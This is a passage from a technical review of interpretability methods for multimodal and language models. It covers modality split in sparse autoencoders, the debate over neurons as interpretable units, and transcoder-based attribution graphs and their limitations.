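Models that handle both images and text add another problem, called modality split, in which one concept activates different learned features for images and for text. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP and similar models, which turn a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another. Training brings the vectors for matching images and captions close together in a shared space. These models do not write text, but developers often use their image halves as vision encoders.

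In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that image and text features for the same concept can point in different directions, even in a shared space. They studied CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, training one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then pairing features that tended to activate together on photographs and their captions. They compared the two directions in each pair using cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. In all four models, the distances were centred well above zero, even for pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

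This test assumes that features which activate together mean the same thing, but a pair might represent two related concepts that often appear together, such as knives and forks. The researchers ran a second test using 65 object categories that people had labelled in the photographs. Each category had at least 50 images showing the object and 50 captions mentioning it. For each category, they found the image feature and the text feature that best separated examples with the object from those without it. The mean distance between the two features was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

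Retraining an autoencoder can change its features, so some of the distance between image and text features might have come from training two separate autoencoders. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing independently trained autoencoders within each modality. For both images and text, features differed less between autoencoders of the same modality than between image and text autoencoders, so random variation between training runs does not explain the whole gap.

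The cost of ignoring the gap is easy to work out. Let *φ* be the image direction for a concept and *ψ* the text direction, both of length 1, and let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between them. The best single direction for both lies midway. It captures a share (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the squared length of each, which leaves

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.489}{2} \approx 0.26$$

So a single direction leaves about 26% of both the image direction and the text direction unexplained. Measured by length, the leftover part is about half the original. Two separate directions would leave nothing unexplained, but then a banana in a photograph and the word "banana" would activate different features, and nothing in the autoencoder would link them.

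Lee and colleagues proved that ordinary training leads to the split. If an autoencoder has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, and each concept is rare, error is lowest when every image direction and every text direction has its own feature. With fewer features, some directions have to share. When the concepts are about equally strong, the ones that share are at small angles to each other, whatever they mean. The image directions for "lemon" and "banana" could share a feature before either shares one with its text counterpart, so making the autoencoder smaller does not reliably reunite a concept's image and text directions.

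### Reuniting image and text features

The most direct remedy is to change the training objective so that matching images and captions activate the same features. Kaushik and colleagues do this with a group-sparse penalty. For an image with feature strengths *z* and a caption with strengths *w*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the photograph activates feature 7 with strength 1 and the caption activates feature 12 with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate feature 7 with strength 1, the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. The researchers combined this penalty with random masking across the two modalities. On image-text and audio-text models, they obtained more features that respond to both modalities and fewer that never activate.

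They also proved that if an autoencoder with separate features for each modality can reconstruct a set of matched pairs, another set of features exists in which each pair has some overlap. The new set still reconstructs everything exactly and needs only one more active feature per input. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result that sharing reduces accuracy, because the new set uses an extra active feature instead of losing accuracy. That feature can represent what a picture and its caption have in common while the others represent the differences. However, the proof allows one new feature for every pair in the data, so three million captioned pictures could need three million extra features. It therefore doesn't establish that a compact set of better-aligned features exists.

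In the simpler case where a single feature has to represent the input on its own, Lee and colleagues found that the group-sparse penalty has no effect below a certain weight. Above that weight, the image and text directions merge into the one midway between them, with the 26% loss worked out above. If the weight rises much further, neither input activates any feature, because switching everything off also reduces the penalty. At the measured average angle, the directions merge at a weight of about 0.66 and the features switch off at about 1.22, in units that depend on how strong the features typically are. The weight needed for a merger also depends on the angle, so one setting can merge some concepts and leave others split.

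A second alignment method, called Iso-Energy, rewards the autoencoder when matching inputs activate the same features strongly. It merges directions in the same way as the first method and has the same drawback, but it has no setting that switches everything off.

To address this, Lee and colleagues train separate autoencoders and then match their features. They calculate how strongly each image feature correlates with each text feature across matched image-text pairs, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and renumber the text features accordingly, which leaves all the directions unchanged. They compared the methods on vectors from CLIP, giving each method the same total number of parameters. The retrieval columns show how often the correct caption or image ranked first, and the last column shows accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs.

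| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption (%) | Caption to image (%) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

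Matching afterwards gave by far the best retrieval and did not increase the reconstruction error. The group-sparse penalty did slightly better at classification, but raised the error by about a sixth. In tests on artificial data, a shared autoencoder was best only when the image and text directions were identical.

Post-hoc matching also has a weakness for circuit analysis, because one-to-one pairing requires every image feature to have exactly one counterpart in text. If the image autoencoder has three features for "banana" and the text autoencoder has one, two of the three will be paired with something else or with nothing useful. The pairing also relies on captions, so it may be wrong for things people rarely mention, such as the texture of a tablecloth.

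*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) describes each image as a mixture of concepts from a fixed list of words, rather than learning a new set of features. Each unit therefore has a name from the start. The method learns a rotation that moves all the word vectors into the region where image vectors lie. But a rotation doesn't change the angles between word vectors, so it can't correct for two concepts that are closer together in images than in text. The method also can't represent a visual pattern for which the list has no word.

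### Learned features inside a vision-language model

CLIP's final vectors summarise whole images and captions. The decoder of a vision-language model processes individual visual and text tokens, and the split between image and text features may be less complete there. Liao and colleagues trained autoencoders on both kinds of token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and report that some features activate for both.

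However, these features were less clean for images than for text. One feature for a park bench also activated on patches of grass. At layer 15, the features scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text on a measure of similarity among the inputs that activate each feature. This gap may overstate the difference, since text excerpts and pieces of photographs may not be equally easy to score as similar. Still, the bench feature mixes two concepts that a sparse autoencoder should separate.

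To fix this, the researchers group neighbouring patches that attend to one another, then train the autoencoder to use the same features throughout a group and different ones for different groups. At layer 15, the overlap between a feature's active patches and a coherent region of the image rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoder still accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the activations.

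A rule that favours coherent regions should help with benches and bananas, which occupy a region of the picture. It is less clearly suited to "yellow", "three" or "to the left of", which may depend on several places at once. The rule could make the features look tidier while making such concepts harder to find.

### The case for returning to neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they need no separate training. They don't change with an autoencoder's seed, and they introduce no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons to reconsider neurons, along with the splitting and absorption of learned features. The study, from the research organisation Transluce, tested whether neuron circuits need to be larger than circuits of learned features.

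They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons kept nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of learned features needed about as many units.

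Two changes made the difference. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this works because the MLP's non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons. Nothing similar favors lining concepts up with the individual numbers in the output.

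The second change was to how they estimated each neuron's importance. They treated the non-linear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given sentence and made one backward pass, instead of averaging slopes over ten steps. This took less compute and found smaller circuits. They also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and could change the answer by altering small sets of neurons. The test sentences were short and had one-word answers, so the study doesn't show that a few hundred neurons would be enough for a long description or a chain of reasoning.

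In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that researchers had misread the evidence that led them to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of that evidence, including a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this as a case of superposition, in which the network stores the car feature across several neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. He attributes the response of the neuron that fires for both cats and cars to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

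The essay also reports new experiments on InceptionV1. When researchers first studied this network, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

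Earlier work was more pessimistic. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses from people trying to work out what 767 units in nine image models respond to. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent ones seemed harder. Both studies suggest that size does not make a network easier to interpret. They differ on whether newer designs help, but the 2023 study used judgements from many people on existing models, while Cammarata examined retrained versions of one network and describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

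For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job at each sign can still count as two clean poles. The figures also depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single concept growing outwards, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it mixed.

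### Testing the claim on a language model

In November 2026, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Next, they traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Finally, they used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. That model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.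 Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

Comparison with random text is an easy test for a neuron's description. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from most others, even if the neuron responds to something narrower or broader. The simulation test is harder, but it covers only strong activations. Weak activations have little effect on average, but they may still matter for particular inputs.

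In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) distinguish what activates a neuron from what the neuron contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that activates for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream (the program is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's), so it contributes a single concept even though its activations look like a mixture. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, most of which represented something related to it, so a fact can need a large circuit even if each neuron is readable.

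In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections to the neuron results

Despite the 92.2% figure, the remaining circuit may still contain many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts)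 models.

These are the neurons needed to predict text in general, and a single task may need far fewer. A falling percentage doesn't mean that larger models are easier to trace. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left out one expert that processes every token. With this expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in its model instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

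Another difficulty is that the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron there may look specialised only because it receives no other kind. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model Goodfire used.

The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of unit. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An average over ordinary text provides little information about such situations. If a weak activation matters only in one rare situation, ablating it will barely change the average loss, but an explanation that omits it will fail in that situation.

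Other researchers accept parts of the neuron results but dispute their importance. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Cammarata also accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This question matters most for circuits, because describing individual neurons well doesn't explain what they do together.

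### How far the neuron evidence covers images

Cammarata's retrained networks provide direct evidence about images, but they are classifiers with no language component or visual tokens. The language-model results from Goodfire, Transluce, Shone and Dunlap, and inneratom-ai come from tests on text. OpenAI's 2021 work on CLIP gives mixed evidence, since it found a neuron for Spider-Man in several forms but none for San Francisco.

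Nikankin and colleagues' circuits for pictures include neurons, but some of these circuits contained a fifth of all components across all positions, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for verbs. Part of the difference comes from the tasks and the number of visual tokens. Part may come from the method, since Nikankin and colleagues ranked components by averaging gradients over several steps, and Arora and colleagues obtained smaller circuits without this averaging. Repeating the picture tasks with the newer method would help separate the effect of the method from that of the tasks and tokens. It would not show whether each neuron in those circuits has a single function, because a neuron can be essential to a circuit and still respond to several unrelated things.

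Analyzing neurons also leaves out the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the stream even if they do not in the MLPs, partly because much more compression is needed there. In Gemma-3-4B, about 348,000 neurons share a stream of only 2,560 numbers. Visual tokens enter the decoder through this stream, before any decoder neurons act on them. Even if every neuron in the decoder had one clear role, researchers would still need some other unit to describe what a visual token contains when it arrives.

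## Tracing one answer through a replacement model

To explain an answer, we need to know which features affected it and by what route, not just what each feature represents. Gemma-3-4B might have one feature for bananas and another for the number three without using either to produce the answer "three". Yang and colleagues trace these routes with an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, for one picture and one prompt.

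Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic for models that process text, and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Several groups then wrote their own versions, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released theirs as a library called Circuit Tracer, which Yang and colleagues extended to handle images given to Gemma.

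### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

The MLPs make tracing difficult. Each one includes a non-linear step, so the effect of an incoming feature on the output depends on whatever else is in the stream. A sparse autoencoder doesn't solve this, because it describes the activations at one point and not how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

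$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})\big), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input at one token, *z* is the list of feature strengths and *TC*(*x*) is the prediction. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest, 48 per token in Yang and colleagues' version. Each row of *W_enc* is the direction that activates a feature, and the matching column of *W_dec* is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. Transcoder features therefore work much like neurons, but there are many more of them and very few are active at once.

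Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder, with about 164,000 features, for each of the 34 layers. They trained the transcoders on 144,000 text excerpts, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions. Training took about 60 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or 480 GPU-hours.

The usual measure of a transcoder's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, the share of variation in the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained narrower transcoders on the same model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. On average, these left 4.9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.8% for sparse autoencoders of the same size. This is a good result for the transcoders because they have to predict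 the output from the MLP's input, while a sparse autoencoder receives the output it reconstructs.

Yang and colleagues also compared transcoders trained on images and text with transcoders trained on text alone. Those trained on both had lower errors in every layer, especially in the middle of the model. But the researchers measured each group on its own kind of data, so the difference might partly be because activations from images are easier to reconstruct. In the early layers, many features stopped activating during training. The researchers believe these layers represent colours and simple patterns, but say they have no mature method for extracting them.

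The replacement model is the original model with a transcoder in place of every MLP. Its predictions can differ from the original's even if each transcoder is fairly accurate, because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. Ameisen and colleagues compared an 18-layer text model's predictions with those of its replacement models, using words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement model chose the same word as the original half the time.

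Reconstruction error alone doesn't predict how large this effect will be. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with simplified MLPs that keep only the most active neurons and add a small learned correction. The transcoders had reconstruction errors in the same range but changed the model's output probabilities substantially more.

The error nodes in Yang and colleagues' graphs record what each transcoder missed:

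$$e(x) = MLP(x) - TC(x)$$

Ameisen and colleagues add the same differences back as fixed amounts, so the rewritten model's outputs exactly match the original's on the prompt they are tracing. They warn that the two models may still produce those outputs by different mechanisms.

### Calculating the contributions

Two non-linear parts remain after the MLPs have gone. One is the calculation of the attention weights. The other is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each stage. Yang and colleagues freeze both at the values they take on the prompt. A head that gives a banana patch a weight of 0.9 then keeps that weight whatever else changes, so it only multiplies the patch's vector by fixed numbers and moves the result. Every route from one feature to the next now consists of additions and fixed multiplications, and the contribution of a source *s* to a target *t* is

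$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{dec}^{(s)\top}\, J\, f_{enc}^{(t)}$$

The activation *a_s* is the strength of the source feature. The weight *w* measures how well the direction that the source adds to the stream, *f_dec*, matches the direction that activates the target, *f_enc*, after the frozen layers in between (*J*) have moved and rescaled it. The target's input, before ReLU and TopK, is the sum of all the contributions, apart from fixed offsets:

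$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Take an invented feature that represents "three objects" and has three sources. A feature for a cluster of fruit has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.6. A feature for pairs of objects has a strength of 0.5 and a weight of −0.2, so it contributes −0.1. An error node contributes the remaining 0.3:

$$h_t = 0.6 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8$$

The contributions add up to exactly 0.8, but over a third of that total is unexplained. The error node supplies 0.3, or 37.5%, and error nodes have no incoming connections, so nobody can trace this share back to the bananas, the tablecloth or the wording of the question.

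The procedure starts from up to ten of the most likely next tokens and works backwards through the features that contributed to them until it reaches the visual and text tokens. Gemma's image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so Yang and colleagues adapted the graph so that a patch at the bottom of the picture can contribute to one at the top.

A complete graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the answer and keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence. They then keep the connections that account for about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. Yang and colleagues use the same two thresholds, which usually leave fewer than 2,000 features.

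Computing one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on a single H100. The features in the graph then have numbers but no descriptions, so the researchers have to search a large set of images and text for examples that activate each one. For a graph with about 1,000 features, this search took 20 GPU-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. Repeating it for a hundred graphs with no features in common would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as training the transcoders.

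Images account for much of this computation. A paragraph of a few hundred words can provide hundreds of useful examples of what activates a feature. Yang and colleagues explain that each picture adds 256 visual tokens to process, but that the tokens from a simple picture may together be no more informative than a single text token.

### What the graph leaves out

Like Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, the graph begins at the visual tokens and leaves out the vision encoder. So when the model answered that a six-fingered hand had five fingers, for example, Yang and colleagues could not determine whether the encoder had failed to represent the extra finger or the decoder had not used it. The two explanations call for different repairs and imply different results with another encoder.

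Inside the decoder, the largest omission comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what information each head moves, but not why the head attends to one place rather than another. Suppose the contribution of 0.6 in the example passes through a single head that gives a banana patch a weight of 0.9. If someone puts a bowl of oranges beside the bananas and the weight falls to 0.3, the contribution falls to 0.2. A reader could not predict this drop from the original graph.

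Ameisen and colleagues found prompts for which this made the graph nearly useless. In one, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is that it had followed "Aunt".

The problem is likely to be common with pictures. When the photograph comes first, the model relies on attention to select the relevant patches once it reaches the question. For "How many bananas are there?", the graph can show that information moved from the banana patches but not how the model selected them, which is a large part of what a circuit for counting bananas should explain.

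Pruning removes routes that look weak. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' text prompts, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% shrank the graph from 236 nodes to 55, and lowering it to 70% left 27. The completeness score, which measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

This may affect objects in pictures more than words, because an object usually covers several visual tokens. If twelve banana patches contribute 0.03 each and one patch with a price label contributes 0.2, the bananas contribute more in total (0.36), but the label ranks first among single patches. Strict pruning could remove all twelve banana patches and keep the label, making it look as though the model had read the answer from the label.

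The graph leaves out inactive features even before pruning, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature can matter because something switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt contains a familiar name. Explaining an invented answer may require knowing why those features were off. Researchers can add missing features by hand if they already suspect which ones matter, or look for them by comparing two prompts.

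Finally, training one transcoder per layer creates duplicate features. If the residual stream carries information about bananas through ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn a banana feature. Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features active in the same graph. They suspect this is a bigger problem for vision-language models than for text models, because visual tokens hold so many features. Someone could mistake a chain of copies for a series of reasoning steps. Duplicates also split a contribution into smaller parts, which pruning is more likely to discard. Ablating one copy also leaves the others working.

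### Turning Mars into Earth

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about which features produced an answer, and the natural way to test it is to change some of those features. Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, then with a picture of Earth, and made a graph for each. Using the Mars picture again, they suppressed the Mars features they had found in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features from the other graph. The features in later layers and the model's answer both changed to ones related to Earth.

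To set a feature to a chosen strength *v*, they add the difference from its current strength *z* to the residual stream, along the direction *d* that the feature normally writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

The result supports the claim that these features can determine which planet the model names. Ameisen and colleagues note that, if attention stays frozen, changing one feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features directly connected to it, because the intervention repeats the multiplication that gave the connection its value. The effect on the final answer is more informative than these direct effects, because the change has to pass through other features before it reaches the answer.

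Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model, so the same changes might not have the same effect in the original Gemma. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on text, the original model and its replacement responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Running the planet experiment on the original Gemma would be a stronger test.

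They also judged the outcomes by inspection, so the experiment has no success rate. Because they suppressed the Mars features and activated the Earth features together, the experiment doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough. For instance, the Earth features might override any planet in the picture, even if the Mars features played little part in the original answer.

### Testing on captions and irrelevant photographs

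Damianos and colleagues tested whether transcoder features identify the parts of a photograph that a word in its caption depends on. They used photographs from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned images, and concentrated on nouns and adjectives. For each word they computed

$$S = \sum_{\ell,i} f_i^{(\ell)}\,\big(d_i^{(\ell)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(\ell)}}\, y\big)$$

where *f* is the strength of feature *i* in layer *ℓ*, *d* is the direction that it adds, and the gradient measures how much the word's logit *y* would change if the MLP's output moved in that direction. Adding up the terms for each image patch gives the patch a score. They then set the highest-scoring patches to zero (one, five or ten at a time) and measured the change in the word's probability.

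They did the same with sparse autoencoders. In their examples, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better, and removing them reduced the word's probability more, especially when the researchers removed five or ten patches. The examples are individual photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that they used small samples and only one model. These results are a reason to prefer transcoders for this purpose, but they don't measure how much better transcoders are.

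In the second test, the researchers asked Gemma for the sum of 20 and 30, or for the capital of France, and attached an unrelated photograph. The graphs showed very little connection between the image and the answer. The highest-scoring patches had no clear connection with the answer, and removing them left the answer's probability almost unchanged.

The graphs are the more useful part of this test. If a model can add 20 and 30 without a picture, removing any ten patches should have little effect. The near-zero change confirms that the photograph was irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the scores were right. A faulty method could still have drawn strong connections from the photograph to "50", and the transcoder graphs did not. The researchers tested only transcoders, so the result doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders would have done worse.

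They also counted how many different tokens each feature activated for. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer activated for a single token, just over half activated for between 21 and 100, and 45 activated for all 2,413 tokens in the sample. A feature that activates for several tokens does not necessarily mix concepts, since a good banana feature might activate for "banana", "fruit" and "peel". But a feature that activates for every token provides little information about any particular picture, even if it has a large contribution in the graph. The researchers also used the shape of the graphs to predict hallucinations, with modest success.

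### Features that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to remove the duplicates. A feature still takes its input from one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\,k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

One banana feature from layer 5 can then replace ten copies in layers 5 to 14. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model must name the country that goes with Copenhagen. With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer.

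Shorter paths also make it easier to trace an answer back to the input, because error nodes have fewer chances to interrupt them. On one prompt, the average path from the input to the answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If a fifth of the influence at each step came from error nodes, about 44% would remain traceable after 3.7 steps and 60% after 2.3. The replacement score measures the share of influence that can be traced from the answer to the input without passing through an error node. On another prompt, it was 0.37 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, although their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.80.

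The simpler cross-layer graph may be less faithful to the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph omits. If the features do interact this way in the original model, the cross-layer graph gives the wrong mechanism and could mislead someone using it to predict the effect of a change in the middle layers.

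Cross-layer transcoders also need many more parameters, because each feature has a separate output direction for every layer it can affect. Yang and colleagues' per-layer transcoders have about 28 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Gemma-3-4B. A cross-layer version with the same number of features would have about 264 billion. It could have fewer features, though, and Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better with the same training compute. They estimated that training one would take about 210 H100-hours for a text model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion, using more features and more data for the larger model.

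With *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that makes this more practical. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a text model, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The training activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes. They compressed these to about 4 terabytes, but the compression they describe introduces an error of 12.5%. Their replacement scores were around 0.8.

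Ready-made transcoders show the same gap between small and large models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) includes per-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to the download page *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the collection has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Someone studying Gemma-3-4B can therefore download per-layer transcoders but would have to train cross-layer ones.

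### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Cross-layer transcoders leave attention frozen. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover it. Before the model converts them into weights, attention scores depend on two vectors, one at the position that receives the information (the query) and one at the position that supplies it (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

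$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The numbers *a_i* and *b_j* are the strengths of the features at the two positions, the vectors *v* are their directions, and *W_QK* is a matrix that belongs to the head. A large term identifies a pair of features that made the head attend. The researchers also calculate how much of each connection in the graph passes through each head to find out which heads' scores to examine.

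In a text-only example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and then whether it is red, and it answered yes and then no. Both graphs showed similar, fairly general features of the word "banana" contributing to the answer, so neither explained the difference. But different attention heads carried the information. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. In both cases, the attention scores came from pairs of colour features and banana features. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

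A graph with frozen attention would not have shown the comparison that determined the answer. Answering a question such as "Is the banana yellow?" about a photograph may require a similar comparison between words and image patches, but these experiments used only text.

The extra detail has several drawbacks. The researchers had to use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer instead of transcoders, because an enormous number of routes through attention heads can connect two transcoder features many layers apart. As a result, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the contributions may hold only for the exact prompt. The method explains a head's score for each position, but the attention weights also depend on how that score compares with the scores for other positions, which researchers still have to inspect manually. Error nodes also still limit the analysis.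 In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found "correct answer" features that directed attention to the right option, but error nodes prevented them from tracing where those features came from.

The number of feature pairs would also be a problem for images. If 48 features were active at each position, one head would have 2,304 feature pairs for every two positions. Across Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads and 256 visual tokens, a single question token would have about 160 million. Most would be negligible, but selecting the important ones would require another round of pruning.

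Other methods replace or divide up attention directly. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a sparse substitute for attention layers, similar to a transcoder for MLPs. Using both substitutes in a two-layer model, the researchers obtained a clear graph of how the model repeats an earlier sequence, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. A head's score for two positions is high when the query from one and the key from the other match in one of these components.

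### Tracing an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. FLUX starts with random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same network at each step. In the part of the network the paper studies, text and image tokens have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention.

The researchers made three main changes. They trained separate transcoders for the text and image MLPs and gave each one the current step number, because activations change a lot as the noise disappears. Without the step number, the text transcoders made twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Since an image generator has no single answer token, they traced the input to one chosen feature, such as "cat eyes", at one step. They also summed each feature's contributions over all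 positions before pruning, which reduced a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to under 1,000. This keeps an object's many small contributions together, but contributions of opposite sign at different positions can cancel out. One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100.

A graph for one step can be wrong for another. Across 20 examples, the text supplied 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and only 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

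The researchers tested their graphs more thoroughly than Yang and colleagues did. When they changed a feature, they replaced only the MLP that contained it with a transcoder. In ten experiments, people compared the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

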